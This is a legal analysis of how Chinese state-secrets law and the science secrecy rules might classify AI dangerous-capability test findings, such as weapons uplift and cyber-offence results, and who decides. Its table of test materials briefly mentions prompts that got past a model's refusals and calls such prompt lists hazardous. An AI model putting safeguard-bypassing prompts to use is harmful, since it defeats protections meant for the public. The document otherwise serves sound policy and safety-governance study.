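# China's scientific secrecy rules and the classification of dangerous AI capability findings

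## Background on state secrets and dangerous AI capability findings

Chinese law allows the state to classify scientific and technological results as state secrets, and it prohibits anyone from giving state secrets to foreign recipients without official approval. AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities and sometimes find something that developers and governments in other countries would want to know. If a Chinese laboratory finds that its model gives real help to someone trying to build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, may it tell anyone abroad, such as a developer with a similar model, a government testing institute or the readers of a journal?

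How China's secrecy rules treat a dangerous AI capability finding depends largely on whether the finding is a state secret. China's science ministry and its national secrecy department set the main rules on scientific secrecy in *科学技术保密规定* (2015), the Provisions on Scientific and Technological Confidentiality. The Provisions do not mention AI, so whether a finding qualifies has to be worked out from general wording about what kinds of matter can be secret, how much harm a leak must threaten, and who has the power to decide.

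### What a capability finding contains

A capability finding is a result, usually from testing, about what dangerous things an AI model can do or help a person do. Testers may give the model exam questions on virology or chemistry, or test it on a practice computer network. They may also measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with what that person could do without it. To do this, they recruit volunteers, give half of them the model and the other half only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless task that stands in for one step of making a weapon. A model that only repeats information available in any library can do well on the exam but give little uplift.

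A finding has four parts, which the table illustrates with two invented tests.

| Part of the finding | Test of help with a weapon | Test of cyber offence |
|---|---|---|
| Headline conclusion | The model gives novices substantial help with one stage of the work | The model can break into a typical company network unaided |
| Scores | Success rates with and without the model, and the number of volunteers | Share of practice networks breached, with the time and cost of each attempt |
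| Test method and materials | The questions, the stand-in task, the marking scheme, the prompts that got past the model's refusals | The practice networks, the tools the model could use, the prompts |
| Dangerous output | The instructions the model wrote | Working attack code, or a software flaw that nobody had known about |

A foreign reader could use each part of a finding very differently. From the headline conclusion, other developers can learn that their own models may have the same ability. It gives almost no help in causing harm, although a would-be attacker could learn which model to look for. Scores let outsiders judge whether the warning is sound, but they also show how strong a Chinese model is relative to its rivals, which a government might want to hide for reasons unrelated to weapons. Another laboratory can repeat the test if it has the method and materials, but a set of expert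 questions with model answers or a list of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards may itself be hazardous. The dangerous output is the hazard itself, and a foreign safety team rarely needs all of it to act on a warning.

A good argument for keeping the output secret may therefore not justify keeping the conclusion secret. Chinese law leaves some room for treating them separately. Article 19 of the current secrecy law allows an organ or unit, where conditions permit, to mark the specific secret points in a document, according to a comparison of the current and previous texts by NPC Observer, a site that follows China's legislature.

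### What makes something a state secret

The basic definition of a state secret is in Article 2 of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), or the State Secrets Law. It covers matters that bear on national security and interests, have been determined to be secret by legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group of people for a limited time. The English translation uses the phrase "vital bearing" on national security, but the Chinese text requires only a bearing (关系), so the threshold is lower than an English reader might think.

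The requirement of legal procedure means that danger alone does not make a finding a state secret. The finding must also be designated (定密), which means formally deciding its level of secrecy, how long it stays secret and who may read it. But the lack of a designation gives a laboratory little assurance, because the State Secrets Law makes designation mandatory for findings that meet the test in Article 13. Under that article, matters that involve national security and interests "shall be determined as state secrets" if a leak may harm those interests in politics, the economy, national defence, foreign affairs or similar areas.

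Article 13 lists seven fields in which such matters arise:

1. major policy decisions on state affairs;
2. the building of national defence and the activities of the armed forces;
3. diplomacy and foreign affairs, together with matters that China has promised a foreign party to keep secret;
4. national economic and social development;
5. science and technology;
6. activities to safeguard state security and the investigation of crimes;
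7. other matters that the national secrecy department determines to be secret.

A political party's secrets also count as state secrets if they meet the same test.

A capability finding fits most naturally in the fifth field, since a test result is a scientific or technological result. But it could fall under another field depending on where it arises. A test that the armed forces ran on a model for their own use would fit the second field, and one that a state security organ ran in the course of its work would fit the sixth. The third could cover a finding that a foreign government supplied to China on a promise of confidentiality. These placements are inferences from the wording, and no published decision confirms any of them. The seventh field is a catch-all, but only the national secrecy department, not a company or a local office, can use it to create a new kind of secret.

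NPC Observer's comparison shows that the legislature kept the seven fields and the three levels of secrecy (now in Article 14) word for word from the 2010 version of the law, so none of this wording is a response to AI. The fields are broad enough to cover new technologies without naming them.

The levels depend on how much harm a leak would do. Top secret (绝密) is for the most important state secrets, whose leak would cause especially serious harm to national security and interests. Secret (机密) is for important ones, whose leak would cause serious harm, and confidential (秘密) is for ordinary ones, whose leak would cause harm. The threshold for confidential is low because the harm need not be serious. Article 13 requires only that a leak "may" do harm, while Article 14 defines the levels by the harm a leak "will" do, so a matter can be classified because harm is possible, with its level still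 open to argument. In Chinese documents, 秘密 can mean either a secret of any kind or the lowest level.

### The rules and the bodies that run them

The State Secrets Law stands at the top of several layers of rules, each more detailed than the one above.

| Rule | Who issues it | In force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Secrets Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress | Current revision since 1 May 2024 | Definition, fields, levels, basic duties and penalties |
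| Implementing Regulations | State Council, China's cabinet | Current revision since 1 September 2024 | Detail on every part of the law |
| 2025 Designation Provisions | National secrecy department | Since 1 May 2025 | How organs and units designate, change and lift secrecy in any field |
| 2015 Provisions | Science ministry and national secrecy department | Since 16 November 2015 | Scientific and technological secrets |
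| Secrecy catalogues | National secrecy department, alone or with the central body for the field | Varies | The matters that are secret in each field, and at which level |

The Implementing Regulations have 74 articles, according to Xinhua's *China Unveils Rules for Implementing Law on Guarding State Secrets*. Article 5 forbids organs and units from classifying information that the law requires them to publish and from publishing information that involves state secrets (State Council, 2024).

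A laboratory would have to read two sets of ministerial rules together, both of which rank below the Regulations. The national secrecy department's Provisions on Determining State Secrets (*国家秘密定密管理规定*, 2025) govern how state secrets are designated in every field, from diplomacy to public health. The 2015 Provisions add rules specific to science, including their own test of harm, but Article 13 refers back to the general rules on who may receive the power to designate secrets.

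The secrecy catalogues (保密事项范围), official lists of secret matters for each field, rank lowest in the hierarchy of rules but probably have the greatest day-to-day effect, since Article 6 of the 2025 Designation Provisions makes them the basis for designation. Provinces can add their own rules. The Henan provincial government's secrecy measures, *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), took effect on 1 February 2026, and a laboratory in Henan would have to follow them as well as the national rules.

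The Communist Party leads the secrecy system. Article 3 of the State Secrets Law makes a central leading body responsible for setting strategy and coordinating major matters. The law does not name this body, but it is almost certainly the Central Secrecy Commission. *加强保密法治建设 筑牢新时代国家秘密安全防线* (2026), a commentary on the law's revision, credits the commission with coordinating secrecy work. The state's national secrecy department is the National Administration of State Secrets Protection (国家保密局), which has local counterparts down to county level.

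Under the 2015 Provisions, scientific and technological secrecy has its own administrators. The science ministry manages it nationwide through a dedicated office, provincial science departments manage it in their own territory, and the secrecy departments guide, supervise and inspect. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, separately sets the military catalogue, and Article 41 of the 2015 Provisions leaves the secrecy of defence science to other rules. Two laboratories with the same finding could therefore be subject to different rules if only one made it in a defence project.

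Article 5 of the State Secrets Law requires everyone, including enterprises and individual citizens, to guard state secrets. The heavier administrative duties, such as putting someone in charge of secrecy work, fall on state organs and on units (单位), meaning institutions or companies, that handle state secrets. A private AI company that has never done classified work may therefore have no secrecy staff when its testers find a dangerous capability. The 2015 Provisions have a wider reach, since Article 3 also applies them to individuals who deal with scientific and technological secrets.

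### How the rules developed

China had regulations on scientific secrecy before it had a general secrecy law. The government issued the regulations in 1981, and the legislature adopted the first State Secrets Law in September 1988. In January 1995 the State Science and Technology Commission, the science ministry's predecessor, and the secrecy bureau replaced the 1981 regulations with new provisions, available in a Japanese translation from Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, as *科学技術秘密保護規定* (1995). Those provisions mainly protected China's technological lead. Secrecy depended on whether a leak would deprive the country of an advanced, unique or competitive technique, and pure basic theory was excluded. The legislature revised the State Secrets Law in 2010, and the State Council issued the first version of the present Implementing Regulations in January 2014. In November 2015 the science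 ministry and the secrecy bureau issued Order No. 16, *科学技术保密规定* (2015), which introduced the present provisions on science and repealed those of 1995. The second revision of the law, in February 2024, wrote Party leadership into the text, required organs and units to review their secrets every year, and added a duty to guard against data that become secret only when combined. That July, officials explaining the new Implementing Regulations told China Daily, in *New regulations to help protect State secrets* (2024), that state secrets were increasingly digital and that the risks of theft had become more varied and harder to see. The 2025 Designation Provisions then merged and replaced two earlier sets of rules, one from 2014 on designation and one from 2017 on the catalogues.

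The law itself has not changed since. The Japanese translation that JETRO updated in March 2026 as *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* lists no revision after February 2024.

The 2015 Provisions are older than the revised State Secrets Law, but they are probably still in force and unamended. When the science ministry revises one of its rules, it records the change beneath the title. It did so for its rules on science awards, *国家科学技术奖励条例实施细则* (2025), which list revisions from 2004, 2008 and 2025, and for its rules on research violations, *科学技术活动违规行为调查处理规定* (2026). The text of the 2015 Provisions in the same official format carries only the original date. The national secrecy department also left them in place when it abolished the rules of 2014 and 2017 through Article 56 of the 2025 Designation Provisions. This evidence is not conclusive, because the awards rules and the research violations rules are the ministry's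 Orders No. 22 and No. 24, and Order No. 23 could in principle contain an amendment. The 2015 Provisions cite the State Secrets Law by name and without a year, so the citation also covers the revised law, which prevails where the two conflict.

### Whether any public source treats AI findings as secret

No known public rule, court case or official statement treats an AI capability finding as a state secret. Neither the 2015 Provisions nor the 2025 Designation Provisions mention AI. The closest thing to an official view is a much more general statement by Ren Kai (2026) in *保守国家秘密，没有“局外人”*, an article credited to the secrecy-education outlet 保密观. Ren wrote, for China's national security education day in April 2026, that secrecy work must extend to wherever the field of national security extends. A reader could take that to include dangerous AI, but it is a slogan about the system's reach and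 does not settle whether any particular finding is secret.

The lack of public records showing that China classifies dangerous AI findings is weaker evidence that it does not do so than it would be in most areas of law. Article 15 of the State Secrets Law requires publication of the catalogues only "within the relevant scope" (在有关范围内), so a catalogue entry on dangerous AI results could exist without outsiders seeing it. Designating a particular finding as secret would also normally leave no public trace unless somebody leaked the finding and a court case followed.

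## What counts as a scientific and technological secret

Outsiders cannot read many of the secrecy catalogues, so the best public guide to which science is secret is the general test in the 2015 Provisions. That test mainly protects techniques that China has and its rivals want. It fits information about a danger less well, because a warning can be more useful when more people have it.

### Which matters the test covers

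Article 2 repeats the State Secrets Law's definition of a state secret and narrows it to matters found in scientific and technological plans, programmes, projects and results. These categories match the stages of state-funded research, in which a ministry writes a programme, approves a project and evaluates the results. Article 17 requires organs and units to settle questions of secrecy at each of those stages. A company that tests its own product with its own money may never go through them. Its test still produces a result, although the Chinese word 成果 usually means an accomplishment and so fits poorly with the discovery that a product is dangerous. These differences probably matter little legally, because Article 9, which contains the test of harm, applies to scientific and technological "matters" (事项) in general, and Article 15 covers matters that units and individuals produce, whoever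 paid for the work.

Article 41 leaves secrecy in defence science and technology to the rules of the departments concerned. The 1995 provisions set apart only science whose aim or main aim was national defence, and named the Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence as the body that would write the rules for it. The 2015 wording has no purpose test and names no body, so it is unclear whether Article 41 covers a civilian result with an obvious military use. But Article 9 lists weaker national defence as a harm, which would be nearly pointless if Article 41 removed every result of military significance from the Provisions. The more natural reading is that Article 41 removes research done for the defence sector and leaves civilian research that happens to matter for defence. A laboratory whose work falls under Article 41 cannot count on the limits that Articles 10 and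 11 place on classification.

### The four harms

Under Article 9, a scientific or technological matter that bears on national security and interests must become a secret if a leak may:

1. weaken national defence and public security capability;
2. lower the international competitiveness of the country's science and technology;
3. constrain the long-term development of the economy and society;
4. damage the country's reputation, rights and interests, and foreign relations.

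Any one of the harms listed in Article 9 is enough for classification, and the harm need only be possible. The wording is mandatory (应当), as in Article 13 of the State Secrets Law, and Article 9 has no provision for weighing the benefits of openness against the harm. Article 9's list of harms is closed, whereas Article 13's list of affected areas ends with a catch-all.

### A test written for know-how

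Three of the five harms listed in the 1995 provisions concerned technical advantage (competitiveness, technological lead and uniqueness). The 2015 provisions kept only competitiveness from these three and added long-term development, which made the list more general. They also removed the exemption for pure basic theory, so a theoretical result with no foreseeable product can now qualify as a secret.

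Two other documents still reflect the older outlook. The science ministry's standard for marking research reports, *科技报告保密等级代码与标识*, gives eight examples of reports that contain state secrets. A report is confidential, for instance, if its technology has reached an advanced international level, is better than foreign technology in the main technical respects and brings fairly large social or economic benefits. A report is top secret if it could lead to a breakthrough in high technology, or if it reflects the country's overall strength in defence and public security. None of the eight examples describes a report that matters only because it reveals a hazard.

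The agriculture ministry's secrecy rules, *农业科学技术保密规定*, apply the same reasoning to farming. Information counts as secret if leaking it would make an agricultural technique no longer unique to China or seriously damage the country's economic interests. The rules also lift secrecy early from a technique that China wants to sell abroad, if a replacement is ready or foreign researchers are about to develop the same technique. This secrecy protects a commercial lead, so it has no purpose once competitors catch up.

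The rest of the 2015 Provisions also treats a secret as property that can be owned and traded. Article 35 covers the transfer of secret results within China, their export, and their use in setting up companies abroad. Article 39 allows secret patents, which protect an invention without publishing it, for matters at the confidential and secret levels. Under Article 38, institutions that award prizes or professional titles may not penalize researchers because their secret work is unpublished. These rules are sensible for inventors but of little use to someone who has found a fault and wants to warn people about it.

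The best-known examples of classified processes come from traditional medicine. In 1992 the national administrations for traditional Chinese medicine and for state secrets classified Pien Tze Huang, a remedy for wounds and liver disorders, as top secret to protect its formula and production techniques, according to the Fujian provincial government (2025). Shan (2010), in *Experts dismiss State secret claims*, reported that the state classified the formula of Yunnan Baiyao, a powder that stops bleeding, in 1956 and that the company no longer had to print the ingredients on the packaging. Both decisions predate the 2015 Provisions, so they do not show how officials apply Article 9 today. But both recipes are typical of what the test protects, because a competitor with the recipe could make the medicine and the original maker would lose its advantage.

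### How far the harms fit information about a danger

Suppose a civilian laboratory in China discovers that a Chinese-made baggage scanner used by airports in many countries fails to detect a certain explosive. The laboratory has no technique to protect, and foreign airports would clearly want to know about the flaw.

Weaker public security is the harm that fits best, since a leak could help a bomber get past the airport police. But it is unclear how far this harm extends. "Capability" could mean only what the state's own forces and equipment can do, in which case a leak must expose or disable them. It could also be relative, so that anything that strengthens attackers weakens the state. The level criteria in the 1995 provisions support the narrower meaning, because they refer to technology that reflects the country's strength in defence and public security. The scanner flaw fits both readings,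 but a new and easy way to make a poison would fit only the broader one, because it exposes no state equipment. Officials would probably choose the broader reading, since the 2015 Provisions dropped the old criteria and require only that harm be possible. The choice matters for capability findings because many of them concern help to private attackers.

Article 9 refers to the competitiveness of the country's science and technology, which fits a remedy better than a danger. If the laboratory worked out how to repair the scanner, it would have something to sell, whereas knowledge of the flaw gives nobody a technical edge. The manufacturer could lose foreign orders if the flaw became known, but it is a stretch to count lost sales of a defective product as harm to that kind of competitiveness. The case is stronger for detailed test data, because measurements of everything the scanner can and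 cannot detect would show foreign rivals how far Chinese engineers have got.

A constraint on long-term development must be lasting and affect the whole economy or society, so a flaw in one product would rarely qualify. The discovery that China's main rice varieties had no resistance to a spreading disease might qualify if foreign suppliers could exploit it.

Damage to reputation and foreign relations is the broadest criterion, because a danger in a Chinese product can embarrass China even if nobody could misuse the information. There are two arguments for reading it narrowly. First, the text protects the reputation of the country (国家声誉), so a company's embarrassment should not be enough. Second, if passengers died and foreign governments then learned that China had known about the flaw, its reputation would suffer far more than from a prompt warning, so an official could conclude that disclosure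 does no net damage. But Article 9 covers what a leak may do and does not mention the harm from silence, so a cautious official has little reason to rely on the second argument.

### The level of secrecy and the core points

Under Article 10, the level of a scientific secret depends on the harm a leak may cause, and science is in principle not top secret unless a leak would cause especially serious harm. The State Secrets Law already defines top secret matters by especially serious harm, so the rule does little more than create a presumption that scientific matters belong at the two lower levels. The 1995 provisions had the same presumption, but anyone who wanted to make civilian science top secret also had to meet a separate list of criteria and obtain approval from the science ministry's predecessor. The 2015 Provisions require neither, and a provincial organ can now make the decision.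 Top secret status matters in practice because Article 39 bars every kind of patent for a top secret matter and the rules on sending secrets abroad are strictest at that level.

Whoever designates a secret must also identify its core points (保密要点), which Article 19 defines as the core matters or information whose security must be ensured. They mainly involve:

- strategies, guidelines, policies and special plans for science that are unsuitable for publication;
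- the goals, technical routes and processes of secret projects;
- resources, species, articles, data and information in sensitive fields;
- key technical know-how, parameters and processes;
- the secret directions in which a result will be applied;
- other core information whose leak would harm national security and interests.

Article 19 helps identify the sensitive part of a matter that already meets the test in Article 9. It does not create a separate test, so a key parameter of an unclassified machine does not become secret just because parameters are on the Article 19 list.

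Most of the list describes plans and techniques, but two items come closer to information about a danger. "Data and information in sensitive fields" could include test data on explosives or pathogens, and the Provisions do not define a sensitive field. The item on secret directions of application allows a result to be public while one of its uses stays secret, as when a laboratory publishes a new ceramic but not the plan to use it in armour. This item more likely refers to uses the state intends than to the discovery that an ordinary product has a harmful use, because the other items concern the state's own plans and projects.

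The 2025 Designation Provisions make it more likely that officials will separate the secret part from the rest. Article 4 directs them to classify as little as possible and to do so precisely. The State Secrets Law allows organs and units to mark secret points, but Article 31 of the Provisions requires them to do so for secret research projects where the points can be identified. If marking is impossible, they can explain the points in an annex or a note. The scanner laboratory could then mark the type of explosive and the method of concealment as secret, and leave the scanner's need for repair unmarked. The whole report still could not be published, since a matter with several secret points takes the highest level and the longest duration among them. Anyone who wanted to share the unmarked part would probably have to put it in a separate document.

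### What the rules exempt

Article 11 of the 2015 Provisions lists what organs and units may not classify in science and technology, and Article 29 of the 2025 Designation Provisions lists what they may not classify in any field.

| Kind of matter | Article 11 (2015) | Article 29 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Already public | Public at home or abroad | Lawfully made public |
| Hard to contain | Effective control over who knows it is difficult | Control over who knows it is impossible |
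| Without strategic value | No international competitiveness and no bearing on defence or public security capability | Not listed |
| Traditional crafts | Crafts already in circulation or dependent on natural conditions | Not listed |
| Needed by the public | Not listed | Matters that the public needs to know widely or take part in |
| Protected in another way | Not listed | Work secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy |
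| Subject to a duty to disclose | Not listed | Matters that laws, regulations or relevant state rules require to be public |

An official can probably classify a scientific matter only if it falls under neither list. Both lists contain only prohibitions, so an official can obey both at once, and neither refers to the other as an exception. The dates also support this reading. The list in Article 29 first appeared, in the same words, in Article 19 of the 2014 interim designation rules (*国家秘密定密管理暂行规定*). These general exemptions were therefore already in force when the science ministry and the secrecy bureau wrote Article 11 in 2015, so the two agencies had no need to repeat them.

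The two lists treat leaked information differently. Article 29 exempts only information made public lawfully. Article 11 applies however the information became public, so it would also exempt a scientific result that a foreign newspaper printed from a stolen file. Article 11 covers publication at home or abroad, while the 1995 provisions mentioned only publication abroad. A laboratory whose finding merely confirms what foreign researchers have already published therefore has a good argument that the finding cannot be secret. That argument covers only what was published, and new measurements or a better method could still qualify as secret. Combining public facts also carries some risk, because Article 35 of the 2025 Designation Provisions allows data to become secret when combined to a certain precision or scale. Neither text explains how that fits with the exemption for public information.

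Article 11's exemption is also broader for knowledge that spreads easily, since it requires only that control be difficult. It is less clear whether this covers a danger that nobody has leaked but that other laboratories will soon discover for themselves. Controlling who knows is difficult if anyone with the same scanner can run the same test. But a strict official could reply that the exemption concerns the spread of this laboratory's knowledge, which the laboratory can prevent by locking up its records.

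The exemption for matters without strategic value applies when a matter has no international competitiveness and no bearing on defence or public security capability. Suppose a study finds a harmful dye in a Chinese-made toy. Publication might damage the country's reputation, which is one of the harms in Article 9. But the study has no competitive value and nothing to do with defence or policing, so Article 11 forbids classifying it as a scientific secret. On this reading, reputational harm alone never makes a matter a scientific secret. The scanner flaw is not exempt because it bears on public security, and the same would be true of most findings about weapons or cyberattacks. Officials might also try to classify an embarrassing study as a diplomatic matter, where Article 11 does not apply.

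The most useful exemption for warnings covers matters that need to be widely known to the public, which would include advice to stop using a contaminated medicine. It fits a warning to a few specialists, such as foreign scanner engineers, less well, because they are not the public at large and publishing the flaw widely before it is repaired would help attackers. The 2025 Designation Provisions do not specify how officials should judge what the public needs to know.

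The exemption for matters that must by law be public is firmer, because it depends on another legal text and leaves less to an official's judgement. Under Article 4 of the State Secrets Law, matters that laws and administrative regulations require to be public must be published. Article 29 is slightly broader than that duty and the matching ban in the State Council's Implementing Regulations, because it also covers duties under "relevant state rules". A developer relying on this exemption would need to identify a specific duty to publish.

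Article 29 also forbids classifying work secrets (工作秘密), which are official information that is not a state secret but whose disclosure would harm an organ's work. It forbids classifying trade secrets too, which is puzzling because the 2015 Provisions mainly protect valuable processes that companies keep to themselves, and these are usually trade secrets. The rule most likely means that a process becomes a state secret only when its loss would harm the nation as well as the firm. Neither set of rules explains how to tell a trade secret from a state secret. This problem came up in a Beijing Review (2014) debate about Yunnan Baiyao, in which one contributor wanted the state to give up secret recipes and let the company rely on trade secrecy, as Coca-Cola does when it discloses its basic ingredients but protects the proportions and processing. The contributor argued that a patent would not be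 enough because 20 years is too short to make the formula profitable.

The later history of Yunnan Baiyao suggests that the exemption for public information may be weaker in practice than on paper. When the company entered the American market in 2002, it gave the US Food and Drug Administration the entire formula, as Beijing Review noted, but still withheld it in China on grounds of secrecy. The Shanghai news site SHINE found the ingredients on Amazon's website, while packs in mainland China marked them as a national secret. The 1995 provisions, then in force, exempted technology already public abroad. The rule may still have been followed, since a filing with a regulator is not necessarily public, a list of ingredients does not reveal the proportions, and separate rules on traditional medicine gave the company its own right to withhold the recipe. Still, a laboratory would be unwise to assume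 that information stops being secret in China once it is public abroad.

Yunnan Baiyao also shows that a danger can become public while the know-how stays protected. At the end of 2013 China's food and drug regulator introduced labelling rules for traditional medicines that contain any of 28 poisonous ingredients. According to GoKunming's *Yunnan Baiyao finally discloses toxic ingredient*, the company then disclosed that its product contains aconitum, a toxic plant. State media said the aconitum was too diluted to harm anyone who swallowed it. In May 2014 the company was still refusing to disclose the full formula in China. The disclosure followed a general safety rule that affected thousands of products, so it did not depend on a secrecy official deciding that patients should know.

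## How a finding becomes secret and who decides

Officials usually look for a matter in a secrecy catalogue and, if it is listed, apply the level the catalogue gives. They rarely start from the harm test, which describes what ought to be secret. Classification is harder when no catalogue lists a finding or when the company that made it has no power to designate secrets. Both may well be true of a dangerous capability that a private AI developer discovers in its own model.

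### The catalogues

The national secrecy department can write a catalogue alone or jointly with the central body for the field. Article 6 of the 2025 Designation Provisions requires the heads of both to sign a joint catalogue. The option of acting alone is fairly new, since the 2010 text of the State Secrets Law required the department to work with the foreign affairs, public security, state security or other central bodies. This change could matter for AI because several ministries share responsibility for it, and the department no longer has to wait for them to agree.

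A catalogue has two parts. The general text (正文) sets out the basic scope of secrecy in the field. The itemised list (目录) names each secret matter and gives its level, its duration, who may know it and which tier of government or institution produces it. The 2024 Implementing Regulations added the requirement to state the producing tier, which was not in the 2014 version translated in Human Rights in China's *2014 Regulations on the Implementation of the Law of the People's Republic* (2014). An item that lists only central or provincial bodies as producers would not clearly cover a company's laboratory, even if the subject matched.

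The itemised list leaves officials little discretion. Article 27 of the 2025 Designation Provisions forbids them to set a level above or below the listed one, and they must keep the duration within the listed maximum. If the body that produced the matter is not of the listed tier but secrecy still seems necessary, a superior body decides. So if a catalogue listed dangerous AI test results, a laboratory would gain little by arguing that its own result was fairly harmless, and would have to make that argument while the catalogue was being written. Article 8 requires the officials writing it to hear from the bodies concerned and from experts in the field, but does not require public consultation.

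Each body with designating power also draws up its own table of secret matters under Article 10, from the lists for its field and related ones. The table identifies the department or post where each secret arises, and the body files the table with the secrecy department at the same level. A researcher at a state laboratory would probably check this table before the catalogue.

A private company may not be able to check either. The rules make catalogues public within a "relevant scope" but do not define the phrase, which most naturally means the bodies working in the field. Article 8 adds that any catalogue contents that are themselves state secrets must have their own secrecy level and duration. A company could therefore be bound by a catalogue it has no right to read.

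### What outsiders know about the catalogues

The surveying and mapping catalogue, whose text is public, shows what the others may look like. The natural resources ministry and the national secrecy department issued it in June 2020 as *测绘地理信息管理工作国家秘密范围的规定*. Its general text applies the State Secrets Law's three degrees of harm to broad interests, such as the safety of important military facilities. This wording could cover almost anything sensitive about a map, so what counts as secret depends mostly on the catalogue's itemised list.

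The surveying catalogue counts damage to social stability and ethnic unity as a ground for secrecy at the two lower levels, though neither is among the four harms in the 2015 Provisions. A catalogue for a particular field can therefore cover more than the general test for science. Under Article 3 of the surveying catalogue, secrets that belong to another field fall under that field's own catalogue. If other catalogues do the same, the subject of a finding could matter more than the technology behind it, and a result about pathogens could come under health rules even if an AI company produced it.

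For the fields closest to AI, outsiders know very little:

- **Science and technology.** Article 9 of the 2015 Provisions assigns this catalogue to the national secrecy department and the science ministry. No public text of the current version is known.
- **Cyberspace.** No public text of a current catalogue is known here either.
- **Public security, health and pathogens, and emergency management.** Article 9 of the 2025 Designation Provisions makes central bodies responsible for organising the catalogues in their own fields, so each of these fields should have one. Whether any current text is public is unclear.

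Agriculture is more open, since the farm ministry's *农业科学技术保密规定* include a public chapter on the scope and levels of secrecy in agricultural science. But an old public text is a poor guide to the current list, because officials must revise catalogues as circumstances change and need not make the new versions public.

### Who may designate

Article 11 of the 2025 Designation Provisions lets central and provincial organs designate matters as top secret, secret or confidential. The organs of cities divided into districts, which in practice means most large cities, may designate matters only as secret or confidential. County organs and companies have no designation power of their own. Police and state security organs designate matters within their own work, under separate rules that Article 55 leaves to set the details.

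The head of each body is by law the person responsible for designating secrets (定密责任人) and may appoint others to do it. The staff member handling the matter proposes a secrecy level, a duration and a group of permitted readers. The responsible person approves the proposal, and the body keeps a written record of both people and the legal basis, which an inspector can check later.

An organ with the power to designate state secrets can delegate it. A body without that power may apply for it if it regularly produces state secrets, which Article 53 defines as an average of six or more original secrets a year over the past three years. The organ must answer within 30 days. If it agrees, it states in writing which levels and matters the delegation covers and how long it lasts, normally no more than five years. The recipient cannot delegate the power further.

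Few AI companies would reach 18 original secrets in three years through safety testing, but they could obtain the power to designate secrets in two other ways. An organ can delegate it for specific matters to a body that carries out the organ's classified work, much as the 2014 interim designation rules allowed for classified research and production. Under Article 16, the national or a provincial secrecy department can also grant it, without the six-a-year threshold, to a body that has no superior or no obvious department in charge. A leading private laboratory could therefore, in principle, become a designating body.

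Even with delegated authority, the company could not classify every finding, because Article 17 limits that authority to matters in the catalogue for the delegating organ's field. A finding that no catalogue lists would still go to a secrecy department.

### Matters that no catalogue lists

Article 2 of the 2025 Designation Provisions defines original designation (原始定密) as a body, acting within its authority, designating secrets that it has produced and that a catalogue lists. If a matter appears to meet the legal test for a state secret but no catalogue lists it, the rules call it an unclear matter (不明确事项), and even a ministry with full designating power must use a different procedure. A new kind of AI finding would very likely start as an unclear matter, unless an unpublished catalogue already covers it.

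Article 24 of the same Provisions makes the responsible person propose a level, a duration and permitted readers, and put matching protection in place. Article 25 of the Implementing Regulations then allows 10 working days to report the matter and gives the secrecy department another 10 working days to decide. The 2014 text in the Human Rights in China translation allowed 10 days for each stage, so the revision lengthened both slightly. (That translation calls the two lower levels "highly secret" and "secret", which are "secret" and "confidential" here.)

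The national secrecy department decides every proposal for top secret status and every proposal from a central organ. Provincial secrecy departments decide the rest and send their decisions to the national department for its records. A company that proposes top secret status for a finding it thinks is extremely dangerous would therefore deal directly with the national department, while one that proposes the confidential level would deal with officials in its own province.

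The deadlines are tight for a technical question. A provincial office with no AI specialists would have two weeks to judge whether a set of test results threatens national security. The first 10 days run from the proposal, not the discovery, so they do not begin while a laboratory is still checking its results. The Regulations have no provision for a secrecy department that answers late, but the temporary protection presumably continues.

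### Data that become secret when combined

Harmless pieces of data can become dangerous when collected in large numbers. An attacker would learn little from the position of one water valve, but could use an accurate map of every valve in a city to find where to cut off the supply. Article 36 of the State Secrets Law requires organs and units to tighten the security of data that become state secrets when they are gathered or linked.

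Under Article 35 of the 2025 Designation Provisions, if a catalogue covers the combined data, the body holding them must manage them securely and prevent leaks. If no catalogue covers them, but their precision or scale brings them within the law's definition of a state secret, the body must first protect them and then report to the central organ in charge of the field. Neither the law nor the Provisions set a numerical threshold for precision or scale.

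This could apply more easily to the materials behind an AI test than to its conclusion. Testers might collect thousands of questions and expert answers from textbooks and journals. Each item would be public and so exempt on its own, but together they could form an organised guide to a dangerous subject.

Article 35's reporting route may also conflict with the route for unclear matters. Combined data that no catalogue covers are also an unlisted matter, and the Implementing Regulations, which rank higher, send unlisted matters to a secrecy department. Article 35 sends such data to the central organ for the field and sets no deadline. The two rules are compatible if the central organ gives a technical judgement and then reports to the national secrecy department itself, but neither text describes that step. A cautious company would notify both the central organ and the secrecy department.

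The table sets out the main routes for a matter that does not follow from an existing secret.

| Matter | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Listed, and the body has authority | The body itself | Proposal due when the secret arises |
| Listed, but the body lacks authority | A superior body or, failing that, the department in charge or a secrecy department | Apply immediately; no limit for the decision |
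| Unlisted, and proposed as top secret or by a central organ | National secrecy department | 10 working days to report and 10 to decide |
| Unlisted, and proposed at a lower level by any other body | Provincial secrecy department | The same |
| Combined data that no catalogue covers | Central organ in charge of the field | None stated |

### Secrets that follow from earlier secrets

Derivative designation (派生定密) applies when a body produces new secret material while carrying out or handling a matter already designated as secret. The new material takes its secrecy level, duration and permitted readers from the earlier decision. A body can do this without designating power, so a company that lacks that power may still have to mark a report as secret.

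Article 18 of the Implementing Regulations requires derivative designation when new material is identical to an existing secret, touches the secret's marked points, or summarises, edits or spells out the secret. It also requires derivative designation when the body that made the original decision has explicitly instructed that work using the secret must be secret.

Under Article 29 of the 2025 Designation Provisions, material from a classified project should not receive a derivative designation unless it summarises, edits or spells out the designated content. Suppose an agency gives a company a secret list of power stations and asks whether a model can plan repairs to them. A report that discusses the listed stations is derivative. If the testers also notice that the model can write attack code for ordinary office software, that discovery does not draw on the secret list and needs an original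 decision. The agency could try to avoid this limit by ordering the company to treat every result as secret, since explicit instructions are one of the four cases for derivative designation. It is uncertain which rule would then prevail, although the Regulations rank above the Provisions.

### A private company's route, step by step

Suppose a private developer in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, tests a new model before release. It has no state shareholder, no government contract and no designating power. Its testers find that the model gives beginners real help with one step in making a weapon, and the company's lawyer thinks that the result may meet the test for a scientific secret. (Whether it would is a separate question.)

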